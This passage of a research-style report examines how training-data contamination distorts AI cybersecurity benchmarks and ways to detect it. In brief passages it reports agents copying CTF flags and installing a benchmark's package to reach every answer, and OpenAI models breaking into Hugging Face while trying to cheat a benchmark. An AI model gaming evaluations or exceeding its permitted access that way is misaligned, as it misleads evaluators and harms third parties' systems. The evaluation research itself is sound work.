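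The choice of score can also create a gap. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) tests whether models can pick out vulnerable Java methods (small units of code). It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of vulnerable methods a model finds with the share of methods it flags that are in fact vulnerable. Six of eight large language models scored higher on the post-cutoff methods alone than on the full sample, including GPT-4o, which rose from 0.488 to 0.528. Szolnoki and Antal write that all four of the strongest models improved, but in their figures DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.302 to 0.286.

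They suggest that the older flaws are harder variants. They may be right, but F1 also rises when a larger share of the sample is vulnerable, even if the model's skill stays the same. A model that catches 60% of vulnerable methods and raises a false alarm on 20% of safe ones has an F1 of 0.50 if 20% of the sample is vulnerable and 0.58 if 30% is. Evaluators should check that both groups contain the same share of vulnerable code, or compare the rates of missed flaws and false alarms separately. Comparing the later group with the full sample also understates any gap between older and later flaws, because the full sample includes the later group.

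Evaluators can largely cancel out differences in difficulty by comparing two models with different cutoffs on the same flaws. In CyberGym, 54 flaws became public after GPT-4.1's cutoff but before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. If memorization raises scores, Claude's lead should be larger on those 54 than on the flaws that both models or neither could have seen. Fifty-four flaws are too few for a firm answer, but the method would suit a larger benchmark.

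### When the dates are wrong

Errors in the dates usually make the effect of contamination look smaller, because they put exposed flaws in the clean group or clean flaws in the exposed group. If a model had seen 30% of its supposedly clean flaws, a true gap of ten points would look like seven.

Uncertain cutoff dates are one source of error. Zibaeirad and Vieira had to infer Qwen3's cutoff partly from its release date, because its technical report gives none. Yang and colleagues took the dates for DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models from a third-party website. Even when the cutoffs are known, using one dividing date for every model can cause errors. CWE-Trace divides its flaws at the start of 2025 for all models, although CodeLlama's training data ended around September 2022. For CodeLlama, the group of older flaws therefore includes more than two years of flaws it could not have seen.

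Even an accurate cutoff date is also not a sharp boundary, because people keep writing about a flaw long after its disclosure. The 2026 Julia advisory for the 2023 curl flaw is one example. So a model has probably read much less about a flaw disclosed a month before its cutoff than about one disclosed five years earlier. Evaluators can exclude flaws disclosed within a few months of the cutoff, but this makes the already small post-cutoff group even smaller.

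Training after the stated cutoff is harder to deal with. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then train it further with selected examples and rewards, and the material for this second stage may be newer than the cutoff. The GPT-5 version that Wang and colleagues tested dates from 7 August 2025, ten months after its stated cutoff. Every flaw in CyberGym was public by then. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on recent security documents during those ten months, the training data may have included some of the 113 flaws counted as clean. The published results don't show whether OpenAI did this.

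A cautious evaluator could count only flaws that became public after the model's release. CyberGym has never contained a flaw that would count for GPT-5 under that rule. The tested version of GPT-4.1 dates from 14 April 2025, so only one week of flaws would count for it, and about two months of flaws would count for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rule also requires a fixed model version, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Zibaeirad and Vieira recorded the exact files of the open models they used, so it is clear which versions they tested.

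The last kind of error is misdating the flaw. An evaluator who uses the advisory's date can put a flaw on the wrong side of the cutoff if its patch came out earlier, as curl's did. This error is the easiest to avoid because the project's code repository records when each change was made.

### How the check expires

A fixed benchmark runs out of clean flaws as cutoffs move forward. CyberGym's newest flaw dates from 21 April 2025, and this is how many of its flaws remain for different models, going by the developers' stated cutoffs:

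| Model | Cutoff | Clean flaws left in CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | June 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 113 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0 |
| Anthropic's current models | June 2026 | 0 |

By 2025, the date comparison was already failing to cover the strongest models at their best. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score on the full benchmark, 17.9%, but was not among the four models with enough flaws dated after their cutoffs. Szolnoki and Antal put its cutoff in March 2025, which would leave about three weeks of CyberGym's flaws. GPT-5 scored 22.0% on a subset of 300 tasks, but only with its reasoning set to high. Wang and colleagues ran the date comparison on its minimal setting, which solved less than 8%. The reassuring results therefore come from models and settings that solved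 at most one task in eight.

Developers have continued to report CyberGym results, including Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Chinese developers for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. For any model with a cutoff after April 2025, every flaw in CyberGym was public before the training data ended. Wang and colleagues also put the tasks online in 2025, so newer models may have trained on the benchmark as well as on the public records used to build it.

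The null results from 2025 can't replace the missing evidence. Wang and colleagues argue that memory should not help much, because triggering these flaws takes long chains of reasoning that nobody has published. The low scores in 2025 supported this, but the argument is weaker for more capable models.

The other benchmarks also have less post-cutoff data for newer models. Zibaeirad and Vieira's 2025 group, which they call the "Leakage Free Dataset", entirely predates Claude Fable 5's cutoff of January 2026, as do the flaws in JavaVulBench, which end in 2025. Szolnoki and Antal recalculate the groups for each model, which is better practice, and already count 59% of one test set as potentially memorised by Claude Sonnet 4. Only 11 of PentestEval's 208 CVEs postdate Qwen-Plus's cutoff of March 2025.

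An evaluator can slowly restore the check by adding new flaws. Wang and colleagues collected 139 usable flaws from a period of just under nine months, or about 16 a month. At that rate, a benchmark updated in early December 2026 would have about 80 flaws from after the cutoff of a model trained on data up to June 2026. If the model solves about half its tasks, 80 flaws would be enough to reliably detect only a gap of 16 points or more between its scores before and after the cutoff. Collecting 388 flaws would take two years, and the developer would almost certainly have replaced the model by then.

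Using several sources at once would speed this up, and the surge of valid bug reports in 2026 should help. Each addition would still need checking, because reports can describe invented flaws, as happened with SQLite.

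## Testing whether a model remembers a particular vulnerability

A comparison by date gives only an average over many flaws. Other checks test whether a model remembers a particular flaw, such as curl's file-name bug, and don't depend on dates. Most are better at confirming such memory than at ruling it out.

| Check | What the evaluator needs | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
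|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | The training data | The text was there | The same facts in other words |
| Log search | Records of the agent's runs | The agent knew something nobody had told it | Memory that the agent used without writing it down |
| Direct probe | Ordinary access to the model | The model can recite part of the answer | Memory that a different prompt would have brought out |
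| Patch comparison | The agent's patch and the project's own | The two are alike | Memory of the flaw without its patch |
| Altered code | A rewritten task that still runs | The score depends on details that shouldn't matter | Memory that survives the rewriting |
| Membership inference | The model's word probabilities | The model finds the text unusually predictable | Training that left little trace in the probabilities |
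| Canary string | A marker in the test files before release | Text with the marker was in the training data | Copies without the marker, and the original advisories |

### Searching the training data

Copies of a text often differ slightly, so developers search their training data for short runs of matching words instead of whole documents. Ovadia and colleagues used runs of 13 words when they built MiST, their family of security models. They lowercased the text, removed punctuation, and collected about 467,000 distinct runs from the questions, answers and instructions in their tests. They then deleted any training sample that contained at least one of these runs. Together with their other controls, this removed about 3.78% of candidate samples.

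Paraphrase easily defeats this filter. Suppose a test contains the sentence "curl erases the saved list when the user gives the file a very long name". Its 15 words contain three runs of 13 consecutive words, and "user" is in all three, so changing it to "caller" breaks every match. The new sentence still contains everything a model would need to know about the flaw.

The filter can also delete harmless text. Many CVE descriptions contain the stock phrase "allows remote attackers to execute arbitrary code or cause a denial of service", which is exactly 13 words long, so descriptions of unrelated flaws could match on that phrase alone. The 3.78% may therefore include harmless samples and leave out paraphrased ones, so it is not an estimate of how much of the data was contaminated. The filter can miss short patches too. The condition that fixed Lunary has too few words to produce a match unless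 the filter also compares the surrounding code.

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, but they can search public collections that developers are known to use. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) searched The Stack, a large public collection of code, for the projects behind five sets of ordinary software bugs. The latest version they checked contained 80% of the projects in Defects4J, a popular set of Java bugs from 2014, and 38.9% of those in GitBug-Java, a newer set whose creators wanted to avoid leakage. A project's presence doesn't show that a model trained on the collection remembers the fix, because the collection may have copied the code before the bug was fixed. Even if the fix was included, a model may retain nothing from one file among billions.

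Evaluators can estimate the effect of a leak by comparing scores on leaked items with scores on other items. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites a study of software-engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked items. That was the largest gap the study found, and leaked items may also be easier for other reasons.

### Looking for recalled facts in the logs

If an agent writes down a fact that nobody gave it, its log can show what it remembered. Zhang and colleagues found that 192 BountyBench discovery runs mentioned a CVE identifier, and 49 of those mentioned the right one. Only three of the 49 succeeded, all on the curl task whose title included the identifier.

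An agent is very unlikely to guess the right identifier, so a match is strong evidence of prior knowledge unless the agent could read the identifier during the task. Eight agents had up to three attempts each at the curl task whose title included the identifier, so at most 24 of the 49 matches could have been copied from that title. If no other title included an identifier, at least 25 matches came from another source. Some agents may have found the identifier online or in the project's files, though BountyBench's copy of each project stops at the vulnerable version, which would rarely mention a flaw that nobody had reported yet. Memory probably explains many of these matches.

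None of those 25 or more runs succeeded, but this is only weak evidence that the memory was useless. Across the eight agents, only about 4% of discovery tasks without a hint succeeded, so we would expect at most about one success in 25 runs if memory made no difference. Zero successes would not be surprising even if memory had doubled the success rate. The three curl successes don't show whether memory helped, because the instructions supplied the identifier.

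Other research has also found that agents can name a flaw without being able to exploit it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 15 automated attack systems in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* and had security researchers read more than 1,500 logs. In about 57% of runs against targets with a publicly known CVE, the systems identified the right CVE but failed to build a working exploit. Some systems could consult an external knowledge base, so they did not always need to remember the CVE.

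A search for identifiers misses anything the agent remembers without naming an identifier, such as a vague recollection that curl had trouble with long file names. The counts also depend on how much an agent writes. BountyBench's custom agents had to write out their plans and thoughts at every step, and two of them, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, account for 131 of the 192 runs. Codex CLI with o3 accounts for six. The format doesn't fully explain the difference, because the same custom agent with GPT-4.1 mentioned an identifier in only ten runs.

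Recalling a fact needed to pass the test is more revealing than recalling an identifier, because the fact can plausibly explain an agent's success and an identifier alone seldom does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from that benchmark, which consists of ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new option called "edit_only", which was not explicitly requested in the task. The model's written reasoning mentioned the option and that it was introduced around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the web framework that contained the bug.

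### Asking the model directly

OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview remembered SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, official fix and tests, and let it question each model over 15 turns. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

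All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. But some of OpenAI's three published examples are more convincing than others.

- **Gemini 3 Flash:** This is the strongest example. With only the benchmark's name and the task number, the model described a bug in how Django checks user names and wrote out the corrected pattern.
- **GPT-5.2:** The model received part of the description, which mentioned an unwanted database query "when username is None". It produced the condition from the official fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint had not mentioned. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the condition a few lines too early, where it would reject some valid logins.
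- **Claude Opus 4.5:** The model quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. These were lines that the fix deleted, so they were already in the project before anyone repaired the bug. The model clearly remembered the code, but an agent doing the task would have that code in front of it anyway.

OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recite, so the audit shows that contamination exists but does not measure its effect on the overall score. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model recited a complete fix. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, so a benchmark with less contamination can still be a poor test.

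A simpler test is to give the model the beginning of a file and ask it to continue. Ramos and colleagues did this with codegen-multi, an older code model, and a corrected file from Defects4J. After the first 11 lines of their excerpt, the model reproduced the next 12 exactly, including the programmers' comments.

The researchers had each model predict the next five tokens at many points in many files and counted how often all five were exactly right. Codegen-multi was right 82% of the time on Defects4J. On Java projects from 2024, which the models were unlikely to have seen, the average across models was still 47%, because so much code follows common patterns. An evaluator therefore needs to compare a match rate with the rate on unfamiliar code before calling it high. A low rate can also be misleading, since Llama 3.1 lost credit on one file for putting a line break inside an otherwise correct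 answer.

Probes can also mislead if the question contains false information. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) asked models about 500 CVEs but supplied information about a different CVE each time. The models often accepted the wrong information and reasoned from it. If an evaluator describes a flaw and the model says it recognises it, that is therefore weak evidence that the model remembers the flaw. A better test would ask for a detail that the question leaves out, and include a few invented flaws to see how readily the model claims to know them.

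The OpenAI and Defects4J probes both concern ordinary bugs, but the method should also work for vulnerabilities, since their patches are in the same kind of public repositories. However, a model may refuse to discuss an exploit for safety reasons, and an evaluator could mistake that refusal for a lack of memory.

### Comparing the agent's patch with the published one

For real vulnerabilities, the most relevant evidence comes from comparing AI patches with the developers' own. Shen and colleagues did this on SEC-bench, a set of 300 repair tasks from OSS-Fuzz and CVE records. Their similarity measure, DiffBLEU, gives 60% weight to the changed lines and 40% to the structure and data flow of the code around them. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75.

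Each model was tested in two ways. On its own, the model saw only the code that the developers had changed, with some supporting definitions. As an agent, it had the whole project, the crash report and the input that caused the crash, and it could test its patch.

| Model | Close matches, model alone | Close matches, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
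| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |

Shen and colleagues suggest that agents gather better context, which helps the model recall the patch, but skill explains the pattern at least as well. The model on its own already had the exact code that the developers changed, which should be a strong cue for memory. The agent mostly gained a way to understand the crash and correct its mistakes. This will lead to more correct patches, some of which will match the developers' own without any memory of them. In OpenEXR, an image library, Codex added the same boundary check in the same place as the developers had, which could have happened through memory or skill.

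Shen and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found no false positives, but this can confirm only that the patches are alike. Arbitrary details, such as an odd phrase in a comment that the repair didn't need, would be better evidence of copying. DiffBLEU ignores comments and treats all hard-coded numbers and text as the same. This stops cosmetic changes from hiding a copy, but it also discards the details that would best distinguish memory from skill.

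### Changing the code

If a model relies on memory of the original code, its score should fall when someone rewrites that code without changing what it does. Shen and colleagues built PatchBench on this idea. They moved each old flaw into the newest version of the project where it would still fit. They then renamed variables, restructured loops and reordered code until the developers' patch no longer worked, and fixed by hand any change that broke the program. The share of close matches fell almost to zero.

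The rewriting prevents copying, but this result doesn't prove that the matches on SEC-bench came from memory, because a skilled repair of rewritten code would also look different from the old patch. The rate at which agents stopped the crash is more informative. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped it in 97.3% of SEC-bench tasks and 97.2% of PatchBench tasks, so it evidently didn't need a remembered patch to pass this easy check. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks contain different vulnerabilities.

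When a score does fall, the model may have been relying on surface patterns rather than on memory. For example, Korda and Evron point out that the file names in Juliet, a collection of more than 80,000 artificial test cases, include the type of flaw. If someone renamed the files, a model that had been reading the answer from the names would do worse, even if it had never seen Juliet.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, found a similar weakness with real code. They fine-tuned five small models to judge whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable, then made seven altered copies of each test function, with changes such as random names, extra comments and code that could never run. Models fine-tuned to give a verdict without an explanation did worse on the altered copies. The fine-tuning data excluded the code changes that the test functions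 came from, so the models could not have memorised the functions during fine-tuning, although they may have seen the public code earlier.

Another of their tests supports surface patterns as the better explanation. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to distinguish vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones, then showed it vulnerable functions alongside their patched versions. It labelled 97% of the vulnerable functions as vulnerable, but also 94% of the patched ones. A model that remembered the patches should have told the two apart. Qwen3-8B had probably learned what kind of code tends to contain flaws, but not how to recognise the flaws themselves.

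A model's score may fall on altered code because the model remembered the original, or because the changes made the flaws harder to find. An evaluator can separate these explanations by making the same changes to flaws that the model cannot have seen. If the score falls by 12 points on old flaws and 9 points on new ones, only the extra 3 points could reflect memory, and in a small test that difference could arise by chance. A score that doesn't fall doesn't rule out memory, because a capable model would still recognise curl after someone had renamed its variables, and could still recall that long file names once triggered a flaw there.

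### Using the model's word probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Membership inference uses these probabilities to guess whether the model saw a text in training, since familiar text should be easier to predict. The usual measure is the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p* is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would score zero.

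Ramos and colleagues applied this measure to the corrected files in their bug collections. On Defects4J, codegen-multi scored 0.15, meaning it typically gave each correct token a probability of about 86%. On new Java projects, its score was 5.63 times as high, corresponding to a probability of about 43%. Together with the exact completions, this is good evidence that the model had memorised much of Defects4J.

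The same model scored 0.38, or about 68%, on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. That was lower than its score on most of the other collections, even though the benchmark appeared in 2023 and the model's training data ended in 2022. Ramos and colleagues explain that the projects already existed and that some of the bug fixes dated from 2017, which makes this a case of source contamination.

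The method is much less reliable for deciding about a single vulnerability, for several reasons:

- **Access:** The evaluator needs the probability of every token in a chosen text, which companies with closed models generally don't provide. Ramos and colleagues tested only open models, before any training for conversation.
- **Predictable code:** Routine code gets a low score even if the model has never seen it. The new projects may also have been less predictable for reasons other than their age.
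- **Small patches:** The score for a whole file depends mainly on code that the patch didn't change. An evaluator could score only the changed lines, but a few lines give a noisy result.
- **Unknown error rate:** Ramos and colleagues did not know exactly which files most of the models had been trained on, so their results can't show how often the method is wrong.

Newer models also showed a smaller gap between the two collections. For the largest Llama 3.1 model that Ramos and colleagues tested, the score on GitBug-Java was only 1.27 times the score on Defects4J. They think models trained on more data memorise less of it. The smaller gap could also mean that the model had seen both collections or was better at predicting code.

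### Marking test files with canary strings

A canary string is a long random marker that a benchmark's creators put in every test file before publication. Developers can search their training data for the marker and delete any document that contains it. Evaluators can also ask a model to complete the marker. A model couldn't guess it, so one that produces it must have been trained on text that included it, most likely the test files but possibly a page that discussed them.

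OpenAI recommends that developers strictly filter training data for canary strings and that benchmark authors password-protect their files. It gives no figures on how well either measure works. Filtering depends on every developer choosing to do it, and it misses any copy without the canary string, such as a solution pasted into a blog post. A model that can't complete the string may still remember the answers, because one random string is easy to forget and some developers remove it from files before training on them.

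Canary strings don't help with source contamination, because a benchmark author can't add one to curl's advisory or to other people's copies of it.

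## Using vulnerabilities whose solution has not been published

Evaluators can't remove curl's advisory from a model's training data, but they can test the model on a problem whose answer nobody had published when training ended. Several kinds of material meet this condition at least partly, but each requires more labour, makes the test harder to repeat, or creates duties to the people who use the software.

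| Material | Labour | Repeating the test | Duty to report flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly disclosed flaws | Constant collecting and checking | Possible, but later models may have trained on the answers | None, because the flaw is already public |
| Live hacking contests | Low for each contest once the agents can connect | Not after players publish their solutions | None, because the organisers planted the flaws |
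| Undisclosed flaws | Experts must find or plant each one | Only until the details come out | Full for a real flaw, none for a planted one |
| Public flaws without a published exploit | High, to build a working target for each flaw | Possible until someone publishes an exploit | Only for other flaws that agents find along the way |
| Current software | Low before the test, high afterwards | Only on an old copy, whose flaws may be public by then | Full for every confirmed find |

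### Replacing old flaws with new ones

The simplest approach is to keep updating the test with flaws disclosed after the newest models' training cutoffs. The supply of new flaws is no longer the main obstacle. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), organisations published 17,223 CVE records in November 2026, up from 3,009 a year earlier.

Evaluators can also automate more of the work. For *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) used an automated pipeline with AI agents to turn public vulnerability data into 920 tasks from 139 projects, covering discovery, proof of concept and patching. By contrast, each addition to BountyBench took people up to tens of hours. Someone still has to check that the flaws are real and the patches complete.

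To avoid putting users at immediate risk, Wang and colleagues included a flaw in CyberGym only if the software's developers had patched it at least three months earlier. For a model trained on data up to June 2026, this rule would reduce the estimated number of clean flaws in an updated CyberGym from 80 to about 35.

### Entering agents in live contests

Hacking contests release new problems on a fixed date, before any player has seen the answers. Players earn points by finding and submitting the flag hidden in each problem. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five online contests in 2025.

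Lee and colleagues placed a program between the agents and the contest server so that the agents appeared to the organisers as a single team. Separate accounts would have filled the scoreboard with extra teams, but with an ordinary shared account, the first agent to solve a puzzle would have marked it as solved for the others. The program kept a separate record of each agent's progress, forwarded only the first correct flag for each puzzle, and checked later answers itself.

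For comparison, the researchers ran the same agents on 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of puzzles from contests held between 2017 and 2023. Each agent had three attempts at each puzzle, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

| Model | Agent | Live contests | Older puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
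| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |

The average was 6.3% in the live contests and 14.4% on the older puzzles. Memory may explain part of the gap, but the live puzzles may also have been harder. The two groups of contests had broadly similar weights on CTFtime, a website that lists contests, but each weight applies to a whole contest and is only a rough guide to the difficulty of its puzzles. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two explanations.

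They also told D-CIPHER not to use any pre-trained knowledge of the older puzzles. The number solved by two models fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a drop they attribute largely to contamination. This is weak evidence, because an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training and may have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge. A difference this large would also arise by chance about one time in ten.

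Another advantage of a live contest is that evaluators can let agents search the web, as human players do, because there is normally no published solution to copy. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER web search on the older puzzles, its score rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or about 62 extra solved puzzles across three models. But the logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or use a published solution, so copying could account for the whole gain. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which gave it access to every flag.

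The main drawback is that nobody can repeat the test. The contests ended before Lee and colleagues could run each agent often enough to calculate confidence intervals. Players then publish their solutions, so a model released the next month would have to be tested on a different contest of uncertain difficulty. The three models ranked in the same order on the live and older puzzles, which is weak evidence that an old test can still be useful for comparing models, because the orders would match by chance one time in six.

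Contest puzzles are also artificial, so success on them is weaker evidence of how well a model handles flaws in working software. All three models are old, so these scores don't show what agents could do in a contest today.

### Keeping a flaw secret

An unpublished flaw can test a model with any training cutoff. PentestEval contains very few such flaws, even among its 83 without a public CVE record. Only one of its twelve test systems, built on the project-management software ZenTao, was designed around a flaw with no public documentation or proof of concept.

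All nine models missed that flaw, but this is weak evidence about their ability to discover new ones. Yang and colleagues had the models look for weaknesses by planning web searches, and the web contained nothing about this flaw. The models also lacked the application's source code. Even without these limits, one flaw would be too few to support a conclusion.

Creating secret test material also takes a lot of expert labour. Two specialists built PentestEval's systems, three others attacked each one independently, and all five then reviewed and retested the solutions.

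Yang and colleagues write that their experts "inject" vulnerabilities, including the undisclosed one, so the experts may have planted that one themselves. An evaluator can keep a planted flaw secret indefinitely, because it exists only in the test copy. CWE-bench uses planted flaws on a much larger scale. But a flaw planted by a specialist may be easier or harder to spot than one a programmer introduced by accident.

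An evaluator who finds a real flaw in software has a duty to report it, because users are at risk until the maintainers fix it. Yang and colleagues promise to notify maintainers before releasing details of any new flaw in an actively maintained project. The CyberGym and ExploitGym teams withhold details until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. Anthropic's policy allows 90 days between report and publication, with an optional 45 more, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*.

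Under that policy, a real flaw could serve as a secret test for at most about four and a half months. The period would be shorter if the patch appeared in a public repository before the announcement, as curl's did. The evaluator would have to test every model within that period. If a company hosts the model, a successful run would also send details of the flaw to that company.

Some flaws stay secret for longer. The Next Web reports that when VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, followed up on the 1,611 entries in Anthropic's ledger of AI-found flaws, only 126 had become published CVEs and more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic could use the unpublished flaws to test other companies' models, but outsiders could not check the results. The test would also favour models that find the same kinds of flaw as Anthropic's. Delaying disclosure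 to preserve the test would be hard to justify, because users would bear the risk.

### Public flaws with no published exploit

Some flaws are public, but nobody has published a way to take control of a computer with them. ExploitGym relies largely on such flaws, so the agent has to develop the exploit itself. Wang and colleagues argue that contamination is less of a concern because complete solutions are not widely available.

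This is plausible for the 520 tasks on ordinary programs. Most of the material comes from fuzzer crashes, and few people have a reason to spend weeks turning an old crash into an attack.

The argument is much weaker for the 193 Linux kernel tasks, because some come from kernelCTF, whose exploits and explanations are public. Wang and colleagues removed the exploitation details from the descriptions they gave to agents, but a model's training data may include the original descriptions, and the AI judge may not detect a memorised exploit.

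Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 193 tasks come from kernelCTF, but we can work out the worst case by removing every kernel success:

| Model | All successes | Kernel successes | Successes without the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | 145 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | 98 |

The kernel tasks therefore can't explain most of either model's score. They matter more for judging advanced ability, because Wang and colleagues treat success on them as an especially strong sign of it. GPT-5.5 leads on these tasks, but its lead could depend on flaws with published exploits. Separate results for kernelCTF and syzbot, the other source of kernel flaws, would help show whether it does.

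Published hints may also have helped with Chrome's JavaScript engine, where agents did better on flaws that people reported than on those a fuzzer found. Wang and colleagues suggest that people report more serious flaws, which are easier to exploit. That probably explains much of the difference, but people's public reports can also contain discussion that helps with writing an exploit.

Most of these doubts do not apply to one of their examples. GPT-5.4 was given a five-line program that triggered a flaw in the JavaScript engine and turned it into a working exploit. The flaw was first reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the original program caused a crash only in a debugging version. The exploit stopped working when the researchers turned the standard defences back on, so it would not have broken into an ordinary copy of Chrome.

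The score is harder to interpret without known solutions, because some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of all tasks. All the agents together, including some with extra time, succeeded on 239. If those were the only exploitable flaws, Mythos Preview's success rate on exploitable flaws would be 66%, so the true rate is between 17% and 66%.

Other evaluators can repeat the test, but it is expensive. Running GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per task, or roughly $31,000 for one attempt at the whole benchmark.

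### Finding new flaws in current software

An agent gives the strongest evidence that it isn't relying on recall alone when it finds a flaw nobody had reported, because there was no advisory for the model to memorise.

Wang and colleagues tested this by running agents on the latest versions of 431 projects that OSS-Fuzz supports. The agents received the code but no description of a flaw, and had to produce inputs that crashed the programs. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes. The June 2025 version of *CyberGym* reports eight distinct new flaws among them, and the final version reports seven.

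The final version adds GPT-5, which caused 56 crashes and found 22 new flaws. GPT-4.1 had also found four of these, so the two models found 25 between them. Agents had found another nine by accident while trying to reproduce older flaws, bringing the total to 34. Those nine had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. By the time of publication, maintainers had patched ten of the 34, and four had CVE identifiers.

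GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4.1 at reproducing known flaws, and Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real ability. If the reproduction scores came mostly from memory, there would be less reason to expect the two models to rank the same way on new flaws. But a comparison of two models is weak support, because two unrelated tests would rank them the same way half the time.

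Training can still help an agent discover a new flaw. An agent may remember an old mistake and look for a similar one, or check whether an earlier patch was complete. The CyberGym runs exposed 18 incomplete patches, one of which still affected the latest version of its project. Human researchers also work this way, and the skill is useful even though it draws on memory.

### Evidence from 2026

The 2025 totals are small compared with a more recent result. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for old bugs, using a system that Mozilla's engineers had built on their existing fuzzing tools. Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs this way for Firefox 150, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. Some of these bugs may not be vulnerabilities, but the developers thought them worth fixing.

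In a more alarming case in late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, possibly by finding its answers. Epoch AI (2026) reports that they combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The models could not have learned about these vulnerabilities from published solutions.

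CVE records suggest that such discoveries are now common. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 major vendors and open-source projects, excluding less reliable sources. These organisations published about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April was about 490.

The ratios can change as organisations revise older data. Epoch AI first put June's total at more than 3.5 times the earlier record, but such revisions have since reduced this to a little over three times.

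The rise continued after July. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security-response teams, predicted in mid-2026 that the year would bring roughly 66,000 CVEs. Epoch AI's monthly figures from all sources add up to about 106,000 by the end of November.

AI ability is not the only cause of the rise in reported vulnerabilities, because more people are also looking for flaws. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), vulnerabilities reported across GitHub quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of people reporting them more than doubled. Reports per person therefore less than doubled. Reporting practices can also change the totals. When Linux began issuing its own CVEs in 2024, it assigned them to thousands of bug fixes that might not have received one before.

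CVE totals also can't show how much a model did by itself, since a person may have chosen the code, built the tools and checked the results. The totals are good evidence that people using AI now find many flaws that had gone unnoticed, but a controlled experiment such as the CyberGym runs is more informative about a particular agent's ability.

### Why discoveries are hard to score

Nobody knows how many flaws were in the 431 projects, so the share that GPT-5 found can't be calculated. The 22 it found would be an excellent result if there were 30 and a poor one if there were 3,000. Similarly, an agent that reports nothing may have missed flaws, or there may have been none to find.

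Evaluators could estimate the total from the overlap between two agents, a method that biologists use to count animals. If the agents find *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws, with *m* in common, the estimate for the CyberGym runs is:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{7 \times 22}{4} \approx 39$$

GPT-5 found four of the seven flaws that GPT-4.1 found, or 57%. If the 22 flaws GPT-5 found were also 57% of all the flaws, the total would be about 39. But GPT-4.1 probably found the easiest flaws, so GPT-5 is likely to have found a smaller share of the rest, which would make the true total higher. The estimate is also very uncertain because the two agents had only four flaws in common. It is best treated as a rough minimum for the kinds of flaw that these agents could find.

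Comparing models over time is also difficult, because once maintainers fix the flaws one model found, the next model has to search software with fewer easy flaws left. It could search the old version, but by then the fixes may be public and in its training data. The fairest comparison is to run several agents on the same code at the same time, with the same time limit and budget, and count the flaws each one finds. This can show which agent is better, but not what share of the flaws any of them would miss.

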